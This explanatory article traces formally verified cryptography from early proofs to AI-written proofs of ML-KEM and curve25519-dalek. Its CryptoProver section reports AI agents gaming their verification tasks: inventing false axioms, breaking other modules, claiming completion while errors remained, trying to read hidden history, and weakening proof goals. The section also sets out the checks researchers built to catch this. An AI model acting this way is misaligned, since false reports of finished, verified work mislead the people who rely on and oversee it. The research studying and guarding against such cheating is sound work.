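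Signal's developers also had proofs about their own code, but those proofs assumed some of libcrux's behaviour. A copy of the code in Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* has the proof tool assume that the first step of the reply succeeds and leaves 2,080 bytes of stored data for the next one. Proving that assumption would not rule out a byte-order bug, because putting the bytes in the wrong order does not change how many there are. The file also contains a test that runs a complete exchange, but a test on a single machine can miss a disagreement between versions for different processors.

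### The argument over what Cryspen had verified

Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, describes thirteen bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs, eleven of them previously unreported. Nine were in unverified code, including the bugs that affected Signal, nonces and the check for a zero secret. The other four were in specifications and proofs:

| Subject | What it should have stated | What it stated |
|---|---|---|
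| Restoring shortened numbers in ML-KEM | Add 2^(d−1) before dividing | Add 1664 before dividing |
| Encryption in ML-KEM | Convert a polynomial back to coefficients before adding others | Add without converting |
| Reading numbers in ML-KEM | Each number fits in 12 bits | Each number fits in 1 bit |
| Multiplication in ML-DSA | x·y | x·x |

The encryption error mixed two ways of storing a polynomial. In a simplified example, a program could store 3 + 2x as its coefficients, 3 and 2, or as its values at 1 and −1, which are 5 and 1. Multiplication is faster with values, and addition works in either form if both polynomials use the same one. Adding 1 + x to 3 + 2x by coefficients gives 4 and 3. Adding the coefficients 1 and 1 to the values 5 and 1 gives 6 and 2, which is wrong in either form. The Rust program converted the polynomial correctly, and the English comment beside that code was also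 correct.

F* would have rejected the false statement about 12-bit numbers if it had checked it. According to Symbolic Software, the build settings skipped the proofs in modules listed as slow, and no automated check in the repository ever turned those proofs on. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as fully verified.

The effect of the multiplication error is harder to judge. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the faulty definition was hidden from Z3, which relied instead on unproved statements describing normal multiplication. The processor also performs normal multiplication, so if Z3 never used the definition, this error alone would not have led it to a false conclusion. Symbolic Software concludes that Z3 could accept incorrect code, which would follow if a proof used both the definition and the unproved statements, since 3 times 2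 would then be both 9 and 6.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first post. He argued that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so reviewers and testers can concentrate on the rest. He also stressed that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as any others. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. Symbolic Software responded the same day by publishing three of the four errors in specifications and proofs, and published the fourth a week later.

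None of the four strictly contradicts Bhargavan, because the running programs did not contain these errors. But F* had not checked all the proofs needed to call those programs verified. Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts any change, which is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip proofs.

Cryspen fixed several of the bugs. Its advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them. On 4 March, Cryspen merged fixes for two errors in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. One error was in the limit on the numbers in a signature, which should have been 130,994 for the smallest set of parameters but was 262,066. The signature format can't represent numbers above 131,072, so no signature could fail the check. A malicious signer could have produced signatures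 that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected, though Symbolic Software did not demonstrate a forgery of anyone else's signature.

flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly sympathetic to Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Symbolic Software has commercial interests of its own. It sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs.

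Kobeissi's paper also compares libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code. It finds the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how the projects document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically. Clear documentation and automatic proof runs would have helped with libcrux, because a user who read its status page would have trusted proofs that nobody was running.

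### Timing leaks that functional proofs miss

Constant-time programs use masks to avoid branches, but compilers can turn those masks into branches. For example, ML-KEM encryption converts each message bit to either 0 or 1665. If the program does this with a mask, a compiler may detect that only two results are possible and substitute the branch "if the bit is 1, use 1665", whose running time may reveal the bit.

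Bhargavan calls this a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries in high-level languages. Cryspen tries to limit it through coding rules, but does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks. He advises anyone with major concerns about these attacks to contact Cryspen before using libcrux.

Division caused another kind of leak, KyberSlash, in several implementations of Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. During decryption, a program divides numbers derived from the secret key by 3329. Compilers often, but not always, replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is usually constant-time. If the program uses a division instruction, an attacker who measures its running time may learn something about the key.

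In slides for a 2025 talk, Bhargavan notes that Cryspen found this bug while verifying its own Rust code and that the widely copied reference program also contained it. A proof of functional correctness would not have revealed it, because the quotient is right whether or not the division leaks. Checks that restrict what a program can do with secrets, such as HACL*'s secret integers, can catch it in the source code.

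Developers can also look for some timing leaks in the compiled program. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-KEM* lists implementations that its developers have checked for secret-dependent branches with Valgrind, which monitors a program as it runs. Valgrind normally warns when a program makes a decision based on memory it has never filled with data. To find leaks, developers mark the secret key as unfilled, so any branch that depends on it triggers a warning.

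This method catches branches that the compiler added, but only those that the program reaches during the test. A different compiler or setting may produce different branches. A check for branches would also not detect KyberSlash. Vale's checker covers every possible run, but it works only on code written in Vale.

### Correct code for a weak algorithm

If someone found an easy way to break Curve25519, the correctness proofs in HACL* and Fiat-Crypto would remain valid, because they show only that programs compute the right points on the curve, not that the secret numbers are hard to recover from those points. Security reductions would also remain valid, because they are conditional on hardness assumptions. The proof about ElGamal encryption, for example, holds even in the toy group with eleven elements, where anyone can find the secret key by trying every possibility.

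This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in widely used internet cryptography during tests of unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so better code cannot remove them. The companies said the discoveries posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which include ML-KEM.

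The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether Curve25519 or P-256 is among them. They urged a faster move to the new standards, which replace older methods of key exchange and signing. This suggests the weaknesses are in those older methods rather than in ciphers such as AES. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

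Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it on a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check. A machine-checked proof in Lean can help, but human experts may still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

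### Comparison with unverified libraries

The available bug counts do not show how much safer verified libraries are. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) found that researchers had received a total of $24,500 for reporting 25 bugs in OpenSSL through HackerOne, a service that pays for such reports. That number cannot be compared with the thirteen bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs, because OpenSSL is far older and more widely used, and also handles certificates and the TLS protocol. Bug counts also depend on how hard people look. A single company found most of the bugs in Kobeissi's paper within a few weeks.

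Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bug. Symbolic Software objected that libcrux accepted two forms of the same P-256 signature, but the rules it cited come from Bitcoin. In April 2026, bshastry reported in *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* that an internal BoringSSL function accepted ML-KEM private keys without checking a hash stored inside them. BoringSSL's developers replied that outside programs could import only the seed from which BoringSSL generates the key. The standard can be read as supporting either position.

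The types of bug are better evidence than the totals. Carry errors and memory errors were common in OpenSSL's primitives, and proofs in HACL* are meant to exclude both. Bhargavan reports that large verified components have remained free of bugs over the past decade. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even Kobeissi's critical paper reports no bugs in running code that F* had fully checked. Similarly, the study of CompCert's trusted base reports that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer known bugs than ordinary compilers.

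In March, Symbolic Software (2026) ran a set of 78 ML-KEM tests on several libraries, which is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. libcrux passed all 54 tests that ran on it, and so did Kyber-K2SO, Symbolic Software's own unverified library. wolfCrypt, another widely used library, passed all 33 that ran on it. Cryspen had already fixed several bugs before these results, and they are weak evidence about rare errors, which tests are likely to miss in any library.

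## 2021–2026: Wider adoption, post-quantum algorithms and proofs written by AI

Mozilla and Google had replaced old code with new code that came with proofs, but Amazon wanted proofs about the code it already ran. Its cryptographic library, AWS-LC, began as a copy of BoringSSL. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2021), Boston, Breese and colleagues proved that AWS-LC's programs for the cipher AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384 were correct, without changing them. They used the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers to obtain a formula for each output. A solver then checks that the formula agrees with a specification written in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms.

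The specification and the assembly code can look very different. At one point, the SHA-384 specification rotates three copies of a 64-bit word by 28, 34 and 39 places and XORs the results. The assembly code rotates one copy by 5 places, XORs in the original word, rotates the result by 6, XORs in the original again, and rotates by 28. The first copy has then moved 5 + 6 + 28 = 39 places, the second 6 + 28 = 34 and the third 28, so the results match. Solvers couldn't handle enough of these rearrangements on their own, so the team had to supply rules for them.

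Each proof covered only certain input lengths, which the team chose so that every branch of the code would run. BoringSSL's programs for the two algorithms were identical at the time, so the results applied to them too. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) also lists HMAC, key derivation, and signatures and key exchange on the curve P-384 as verified. Every proof ran in under 12 minutes.

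Amazon used the proof assistant HOL Light for Curve25519, partly because of a rare bug. Amazon Web Services (2024) described a mistake in a seldom-used part of an X25519 program that caused a very small share of TLS connections to fail. Customers noticed because Amazon was handling 50 million TLS requests per second. At that rate, a bug as rare as the one Valsorda described in P-256, about one in four billion, would occur roughly every minute and a half. The HOL Light proofs cover the finished machine code, so they don't depend on a compiler.

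Ahman and colleagues report that HACL* also gained new users, including Python, the mbedTLS library and the Tezos blockchain. Python adopted it after a security flaw in its SHA-3 code, which it had copied from the algorithm's designers. In 2022 Nicky Mouha found that this code could write past the end of an array when it received about 4 gigabytes of data. Python's source code now includes HACL* code for five families of hash functions and for HMAC. According to the online discussion *15,000 lines of verified cryptography now in Python*, the full set is in version 3.14, released in October 2025. For HMAC, Python uses the verified code only when OpenSSL's is unavailable.

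### Why ML-KEM needed new proofs

A large enough quantum computer could break X25519. Nobody has one yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so browsers had to change their key exchange early. In Firefox 132, released in October 2024, Mozilla replaced an experimental version of ML-KEM with the final standard and turned on post-quantum key exchange by default for desktop users. Firefox combines ML-KEM with X25519, so an attacker has to break both.

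The existing proofs about Curve25519 did not help with the new half, ML-KEM, which works with polynomials that have 256 coefficients, each a number modulo 3329. Such small numbers need no limbs or long chains of carries, so a simple program for ML-KEM is easier to get right than one for an elliptic curve, but it is slow. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains that fast programs postpone the reduction modulo 3329 for as long as possible, much as fast elliptic-curve code postpones carries.

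Coefficients are usually stored in signed 16-bit words, which hold numbers up to 32,767. A program can safely add nine numbers below 3329, because their sum is at most 9·3328 = 29,952, but ten can add up to 33,280, which overflows. Testing with random numbers would almost never reveal this overflow, because the sum of ten exceeds the limit only about once in 440 trillion attempts.

At least five groups have verified ML-KEM programs:

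| Project | Language of the program | Proof tools | Main guarantees | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libcrux, from Cryspen | Rust, with a translation to C | hax and F* | Correct results, no crashes, constant-time source code | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
| Formosa, an academic project | Jasmin | EasyCrypt | Correct results, constant-time code, security of the design | Signal |
| mlkem-native, from Amazon and others | C and assembly | CBMC and HOL Light | Memory safety and no overflows in C, correct results in assembly | AWS-LC |
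| corecrypto, from Apple | C and assembly | SAW, Cryptol and Isabelle | Correct results | Apple's operating systems |
| SymCrypt, from Microsoft | Rust | Aeneas and Lean | Correct results, no crashes | Test versions of Windows |

*Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024) announced the libcrux program before the standard was final. The program had grown to 16,000 lines of Rust by March 2025, when *Using Formally Verified Post-Quantum Algorithms at Scale* (Bhargavan, Erbsen and colleagues, 2025) described the work. ML-KEM packs coefficients into 1, 4, 5, 10, 11 or 12 bits each. Each size needed a packing and an unpacking routine, for both ordinary and vector instructions, which made 24 hand-optimised routines. The team wrote one automatic proof procedure that handled all 24, but the rest of the proof still needed many lines of handwritten F*. Cryspen's *libcrux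 ml kem* lists the portable code and the version for Intel's vector instructions as verified, but does not list the version for ARM's. It emerged later, in the dispute over libcrux, that Cryspen's build settings also skipped some of the proofs.

The Jasmin programs have the most complete chain of proofs. Jasmin lets a programmer choose individual instructions and registers, as in assembly, but also offers loops and procedures. Its compiler has been proved correct in Rocq, and a translator turns Jasmin programs into EasyCrypt, where people can prove properties of them. In *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*, Almeida and colleagues used EasyCrypt to prove that breaking ML-KEM's design would require solving a variant of Module-LWE, the problem of solving equations to which small random errors have been added. They also connected that theorem to two constant-time Jasmin programs, much as earlier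 work had done for SHA-3. In Microsoft's tests on an Intel processor, the Jasmin program that uses vector instructions was two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's C code at creating and recovering shared secrets.

mlkem-native's guarantees are narrower. CBMC, an automatic checker for C, proves that no array access or calculation goes out of bounds, but not that the C code computes ML-KEM. HOL Light proves correct results for the assembly routines, which do most of the heavy work. Amazon publishes a document that lists the remaining gaps, including the fact that people have to compare the assumptions of the two tools by hand. The new code roughly doubled the speed of ML-KEM in AWS-LC.

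In May 2026, Apple published proofs of ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA for a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. The proofs took over 50,000 steps. While working on them, Apple found that an early ML-DSA program lacked a step, so in rare cases a number could leave its permitted range and corrupt the result. Apple's existing tests would not have caught this error.

### Chrome's ML-KEM code

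Chrome's ML-KEM code is probably unverified, since no published machine-checked proof appears to cover it. The code is part of BoringSSL, whose developers wrote their own implementation instead of adopting one of the five above. BoringSSL's *Implement X25519MLKEM768 for TLS* records the change that combined this code with X25519.

Google intended to use verified code. Cryspen's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* announced a partnership with Google, and Erbsen, who had brought Fiat-Crypto into BoringSSL, was among the speakers in March 2025. But Bhargavan and colleagues listed BoringSSL under future work, and a September 2026 list of libcrux's users includes Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH but not Chrome.

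Their talk describes some of the obstacles. The code has to compile in about 100 build configurations, with several compilers and on machines with different byte orders, and it has to match BoringSSL's existing functions and key formats. The generated C took up about 40 kilobytes, more than the Rust original, partly because the translator made a separate copy for each key size.

BoringSSL's ML-KEM code has done well in tests. bshastry compared five libraries in about 181 million calls and found no differences in the results of the functions they shared. That many calls would expose most ordinary mistakes, but would probably miss an overflow that occurs once in 440 trillion attempts. When Chrome sets up a connection with the new key exchange, it runs verified field arithmetic for X25519 and apparently unverified arithmetic for ML-KEM.

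### From generated code to code as programmers wrote it

HACL* and Fiat-Crypto both generated the C code that browsers use. Generating the code let the researchers control what kind of code they had to reason about, but software engineers worried about maintaining files they hadn't written. Boston and colleagues found that teams were reluctant to change their source code even to add annotations that had no effect on the program. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft therefore all proved properties of programs that their own engineers could keep editing.

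Appel had done this for OpenSSL's SHA-256 in 2015, but in C, where much of the proof concerns memory. Rust helps, as it did with Bert13, because while a function has permission to change a variable, the compiler prevents any other code from reading or changing it. Changing the variable in place is then equivalent to taking the old value and returning a new one. Aeneas, a tool from Microsoft and Inria, uses this equivalence to translate Rust programs into mathematical functions in Lean.

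*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, a September 2026 paper by Son Ho and colleagues, illustrates the process with a function that ML-KEM needs constantly. It reduces a number x below 2·3329 to its remainder modulo 3329. Ordinary division could leak secrets through its timing, so the function uses a method called Barrett reduction, which multiplies by a fixed approximation of 1/3329 instead. With the constants written out and the notation slightly simplified, the Rust code is:

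```rust
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let t = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - t * 3329;
}
```

The constant 1290168 is 2^32/3329, rounded up. Multiplying by it and then shifting right by 32 places, which divides by 2^32, gives the number of times 3329 goes into x. For x = 5000, the product is 6,450,840,000, which contains 2^32 once, so t is 1 and the function leaves 5000 − 3329 = 1671. Aeneas turns this into a Lean function that returns the new x:

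```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * 1290168
  let t ← y >>> 32
  let z ← t * 3329
  x - z
```

Each arrow marks a step that could fail, for example because a product is too large for 64 bits. `Result` means that the function returns either a number or a failure. The programmer, or an AI agent, then states what the function should do:

```lean
theorem reduce_correct (x : U64) (h : x < 2 * 3329) :
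  reduce x {| r => r = x % 3329 |}
```

In words, if x is less than 6658, the function finishes without failing and returns the remainder of x divided by 3329. The proof has two lines. The first makes Lean use the definition of `reduce`. The second goes through the function's steps in order and leaves three statements about whole numbers to prove: the second product fits in 64 bits, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is the right remainder. An automatic procedure proves all three.

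If the programmer had rounded the constant down to 1290167, the product for x = 3329 would be 1,353 short of 2^32. Then t would be 0, and the function would return 3329 instead of 0. The function would still return the right answer for every other permitted input, but the proof would fail.

The ordinary Rust compiler uses the same source file, so engineers can change the program without learning Lean. After each change, Aeneas produces a new Lean version and Lean rechecks the proofs. If a proof fails, either it needs updating or the change introduced a mistake. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code already runs in the early test versions of Windows sent to volunteers. The ML-KEM code also creates and recovers shared secrets 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the C code it replaces.

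### Agents write the proofs

Ho and colleagues' work contains 237,160 lines of Lean for 16,680 lines of Rust, or about 14 to one, compared with about two lines of F* for each line of generated C in HACL*. AI agents wrote most of the Lean proof text, and a person might never have written so much.

An agent first helps to turn the standard into a Lean specification and studies the Rust code. It then states a theorem for every function, leaving all the proofs blank. People review the main theorems before the agent writes the proofs. While writing them, it may not edit the specifications, the axioms or the Rust code without a person's approval. Agents produced about 5,100 theorems this way, with some 125,000 lines of proof.

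The team spent about six months on its first large piece of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, which converts polynomials into a form that is faster to multiply. By September 2026, an AI agent could specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain from these figures, because both their tools and the AI models changed during the work. Much of the proof automation also did not exist during the first six months, and later algorithms could reuse earlier proofs. ML-DSA, for instance, uses much the same mathematics as ML-KEM.

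They put the current cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, although it varies widely. They asked three recent models to complete seven hard proofs. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed all seven in single sessions, and it was 2.8 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40% as much.

Proofs by agents can also find bugs, such as one in the code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. When the program recovers a shared secret, it encrypts the result again and compares that with the ciphertext it received, to detect tampering. The comparison should return 255 if the two match and 0 if they don't. It first computes a 16-bit number d, which is 0 only when they match, then subtracts 1, shifts right and keeps the last 8 bits. The program shifted by 8 places instead of 16. If d was 65,535, for example, it computed 65,534, shifted that to 255, and reported that two different ciphertexts matched.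 The program could then return a value that depended on the secret after someone had tampered with the ciphertext. Lean could not prove the theorem until someone changed the 8 to 16, after which the proof was automatic.

Amazon's experience is similar. Kostic and Chapman (2026) report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* that people wrote all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code, its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. A person had to debug the model's first draft, and verifying the transform and its inverse took two weeks. For the next routine, which generates random coefficients, they let the model run HOL Light itself. ML-KEM's version of this routine has 150 lines of code but needed 2,800 lines of proof. The ML-DSA proof took a week, and a person still guided the model.

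### CryptoProver and its false success

In these projects, people followed the agents' work closely. CryptoProver, a system from Stanford University and other institutions, leaves more of the supervision to a program. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses. The proofs are written in Verus, which uses the solver Z3 to check Rust code against contracts. If a programmer writes `admit()` in place of a proof, Verus accepts the statement for the time being.

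An early version of the system received the library with all 1,178 proofs replaced by `admit()`. It worked for 52 hours, at a cost of $1,452, and reported completing 97.1% of them. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the system had invented and that 5 others broke proofs in neighbouring modules.

Ten of the 11 axioms were false. The most extreme one was about the function that compresses a point on the curve into 32 bytes. It stated that any bytes were the compressed form of any point, so Verus would accept a compression function that always returned zeros. The reports for individual modules showed no sign of the problem, because Verus assumes that axioms are true and correctly checks what follows from them.

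The instructions had forbidden new axioms and damage to other modules, but nothing enforced either rule. A program enforced a third rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. In fresh sessions, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements without inventing axioms, for $45. Sun and colleagues attribute the invented axioms to very long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own notes.

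The final version of CryptoProver therefore never relies on the agent's own account of its progress. It works as follows:

1. A control program takes the next module from a list that the researchers have put in order. It starts a fresh session and gives the agent the module, the statements still to prove and notes on earlier failures.
2. The agent searches for useful lemmas, then writes intermediate statements and proofs.
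3. The control program runs Verus and the mechanical checks in the table below.
4. If everything passes and no `admit()` remains, it accepts the module. Otherwise it sends the errors back for another round, and it may start a new session if the agent has stopped making progress. Some violations, such as a new axiom, end the attempt at once.
5. At the end, Verus checks the whole library again.

| Check | What it rejects |
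|---|---|
| Admit count | A round that leaves as many unproved statements as before |
| Axiom drift | New axioms |
| Specification drift | Changes to the specification that the agent has to prove |
| Sibling check | Edits that break other modules |
| Tooling drift | Edits to the control program, the verifier's settings or the agent's tools |
| History recovery | Commands that read old source code, and perhaps the original proofs, from version control |
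| Frozen files | Edits to any file the researchers have locked |
| Forbidden constructs | Other commands that make Verus accept a statement without proof |

The rule against changing specifications was too strict at first, because it also stopped the agent from changing intermediate statements it had written itself. At least two of those were false and so could not be proved. The researchers then allowed the agent to correct its own statements, but not the contracts that people had supplied.

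### What the 11.4 hours measured

For the main experiment, people supplied the Rust code, the contracts for the library's public functions, the definitions used in those contracts, and a trusted library. The trusted library contained specifications of the field, general facts about arithmetic and 48 axioms. The agent had to write all the intermediate statements and proofs connecting the trusted library to the public contracts.

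CryptoProver, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. Verus accepted the whole library, with the Rust code unchanged and no new axioms. The agent wrote 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the existing human-written proof, and used about half as many lines. Of its functions, 108 had no counterpart in the human version. The older Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

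Without CryptoProver's control program, tools and checks, the same model stopped after 7.4 hours and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. The run cost $1,117. The model also tried 38 times to look through the project's history and 5 times to download material, but the researchers had cut off its access.

Three people had previously spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek. It is tempting to set that against 11.4 hours, but Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

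- The clock started after people had written the contracts, the definitions and the trusted library, divided the work into modules and decided their order.
- The five months are a period on the calendar, not a count of hours worked.
- The researchers had developed their instructions and checks on this same library, and the 11.4 hours leave out the earlier attempts.
- Some comments from the original project remained in the files, including three that described how to approach a proof.

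Another experiment partly addresses the objection about the trusted library. The researchers removed the proofs throughout curve25519-dalek, including those of the arithmetic facts, but kept all the statements. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 1,430 of the 1,433 statements for $748. The human version had left eight statements unproved, including the three that the model missed. An agent can therefore also prove most of the trusted facts, at least when someone has already worked out which facts to state.

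CryptoProver also verified a Rust program for ChaCha20, this time without an earlier proof as a model. The run took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. The task was much smaller, with 13 items for Verus to check. The proof covered the portable code but not the faster versions that use vector instructions. People again wrote the specification.

### What people still have to check

Neither Lean nor Verus checks whether a theorem states the right property. If the contract for the compression function had required only that it return 32 bytes, CryptoProver could have passed every check with a valid but nearly useless proof. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions, so people have to review the theorem statements carefully.

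For ML-KEM, the core of the Lean specification that reviewers need to read has 308 lines, compared with about 25,000 lines of proof about the program. The specification follows the official standard almost line by line, so a reviewer can read the two side by side. Agents sometimes help to draft it, so independent checks are important. The team runs it on official test cases and proves properties that a correct specification should have, for example that ML-KEM's decryption fails no more often than the standard states.

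Reviewers also have to examine the assumptions. Microsoft's proofs rely on descriptions of 133 processor operations and helper functions. Eleven of these descriptions are axioms, and the rest are small Rust programs that the team can test against real processors. The proofs also depend on Aeneas and the Rust compiler, and on callers meeting each function's conditions. The theorem about recovering a shared secret, for example, assumes that the program has already validated the private key.

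In CryptoProver's case, the trusted library includes a lemma that shifting a 128-bit number left multiplies it by a power of two. The lemma had not been proved, and Verus was set to accept it until better support became available. Both the agent's proofs and the human ones use it. The eight checks do not flag it because they look only for assumptions that the agent has added. They also catch only the kinds of cheating that the researchers thought of.

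People may eventually have to repair these proofs as well. In the experiment that removed every proof from curve25519-dalek, the agent used Z3 to settle difficult multiplications in one step 409 times, compared with 92 in the human version. Such proofs are shorter, but when one fails after a change to the code, Z3 may run out of time without indicating which step is wrong. The human version splits some of the same calculations into many small steps, partly to avoid this.

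Timing leaks also need separate work, since neither the SymCrypt proofs nor CryptoProver's cover them. SymCrypt's developers write their Rust in a constant-time style and use automated tools to look for leaks in the compiled programs. This gives some protection but doesn't prove that the programs are free of timing leaks.

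## How long the path took and what the time was spent on

Mozilla became the first browser vendor to ship verified cryptography when it released Firefox 57 in November 2017. How long that took depends on what you count as the start.

| Starting point | Years until Firefox 57 | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1982: the first security proofs, by Goldwasser and Micali | 35 | How long cryptographers had been proving their designs secure |
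| 2005: Halevi's call for a proof checker | 12 | The time from a request for computer help with such proofs to verified code in a browser |
| 2006: publication of Curve25519 | 11 | The age of the algorithm that Firefox verified first |
| 2011: EasyCrypt | 6 | The time since cryptographers got a convenient tool for checking security proofs |
| 2016: start of Project Everest | Under 2 | How long a large, funded team took to get its first code into a browser |

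The longest interval is probably the least informative. The proof about Firefox's X25519 code uses no security reduction and descends directly from program verification. Program verification was already well enough known in 1979 for Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis to publish a critique of it, which Donaldson's memoir *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes at length. Counting from 1979 gives 38 years.

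Halevi's proposal and EasyCrypt also concerned proofs about designs. F*, the language used for Firefox's verified code, also dates from 2011, but Ahman and colleagues write that its developers completely redesigned it in 2015. For a long period in the 11 years after Curve25519 was published, browser makers had little reason to verify it. In September 2017 Mozilla still described the algorithm as recently standardised.

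The shortest interval leaves out the preparation. Everest began with people who had already spent years on F* and other verified systems. *A Verified Extensible Library of Elliptic Curves* (Zinzindohoué, Bartzia and Bhargavan, 2016) presented a predecessor of HACL* in June 2016, and work on it had probably begun before Everest. That work was a response to practitioners who had posed verifying new elliptic-curve code as an open challenge at a 2015 workshop. Firefox shipped verified elliptic-curve code less than three years after the workshop. That may be the fairest measure of how quickly researchers met a specific request, but they could do it only because of decades of earlier work.

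### What held verified code back

For much of the period, researchers lacked the necessary ideas. Cryptographers needed precise definitions of security before they could prove anything, and then a way to write their proofs as programs. Those verifying code needed a logic that could express both the mathematics and what happens in a computer's memory. As late as 2015, according to Ahman and colleagues, F* was too weak for the proofs its developers wanted to do. Another idea came with the 2016 curve library, which verified arithmetic once for many ways of splitting numbers into limbs. An earlier proof about assembly code for Curve25519 would have needed redoing for each new layout.

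The tools also weren't adequate for C, as Adam Langley found and described in the ImperialViolet blog post *A shallow survey of formal methods for C code* (2014). SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proofs, accepted a function that added limbs, but Langley couldn't get it to reason about the large number that the limbs represent. Langley did achieve this for addition with Frama-C, a tool for C programs. The later HACL* paper says that Langley failed to prove even modular addition, which understates how far the attempt got.

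Langley's attempt failed at multiplication. The solver, Z3, had to show that each product of two 32-bit numbers fitted into 64 bits. This is the same easy fact every time, but Z3 got slower as it went through the function and stalled about a quarter of the way in. Langley left it running, and it proved one more case after six hours, then spent 12 hours on the next without success. He concluded that Curve25519 ought to be an ideal target, yet no tool could "get even 20 lines into it".

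Langley had a clear specification, working C code and a job at a company with its own browser, so the tools were probably the main obstacle by then. Ahman and colleagues write that in 2016 the tools for low-level verified software on Everest's scale did not exist, so they developed the tools and the programs together. Other tools also improved, and AdaCore's *Using SPARK to prove 255-bit Integer Arithmetic from Curve25519* (2019) reports that SPARK, the company's own product, could now prove what Langley had wanted and more.

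Early verified code was too slow to replace the code already in use. The curve library of June 2016 ran about 100 times slower than optimised C, partly because it was written in a high-level language. HACL* had closed that gap by 2017, mainly by compiling to C. Ahman and colleagues write that without competitive speed, many conversations with possible users "would simply have been non-starters". When they later offered Microsoft's Windows teams verified code for reading network messages, the teams would accept at most a 2% loss in throughput.

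Missing specifications hardly delayed Firefox, because Curve25519 had a public standard that fitted into 73 lines of F*. Everest lost far more time to them in other work. Some Windows network formats had almost no specification apart from the behaviour of the existing code. The team had to reconstruct more than a hundred kinds of message by reading and testing that code, which they call "specification archaeology". Formalising a written standard can also take a long time. An intern spent two summers turning several hundred pages of standards for the web certificate format into about 6,700 lines of F*.

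Finally, maintainers had to accept the code. For Firefox this went quickly, partly because the researchers and Mozilla worked closely together. The joint talk by Beurdouche and colleagues listed four people from Everest and four from Mozilla, and some of the researchers interned at Mozilla. *Shipping (some) HACL*, written by a Mozilla engineer, calls "Talk to each other and work together" the most valuable lesson of the project.

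Adoption took longer elsewhere. Linux took about 18 months because of the dispute over Zinc. Python needed changes to the proofs because HACL* had not fully modelled what happens when a computer runs out of memory.

### Effort and upkeep

HACL*'s first primitives took person-weeks or person-months. Zinzindohoué and colleagues wrote about two lines of proof per line of code for the simple primitives and up to six for those with large-number arithmetic.

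Those figures leave out the work spent on the tools. Everest began with 25 interested participants and grew to five main locations, with many interns and doctoral students. Ahman and colleagues say that improving F* took a significant share of the project's resources. At least one person worked for several years on the system that automatically rebuilt the code and rechecked the proofs. Some programs that look trivial also took a lot of work to verify. A doubly linked list, in which each item points to the ones before and after it, is a standard exercise for programming students, but one team member needed more than six months to verify one. The difficulty was proving which parts of memory each change left alone.

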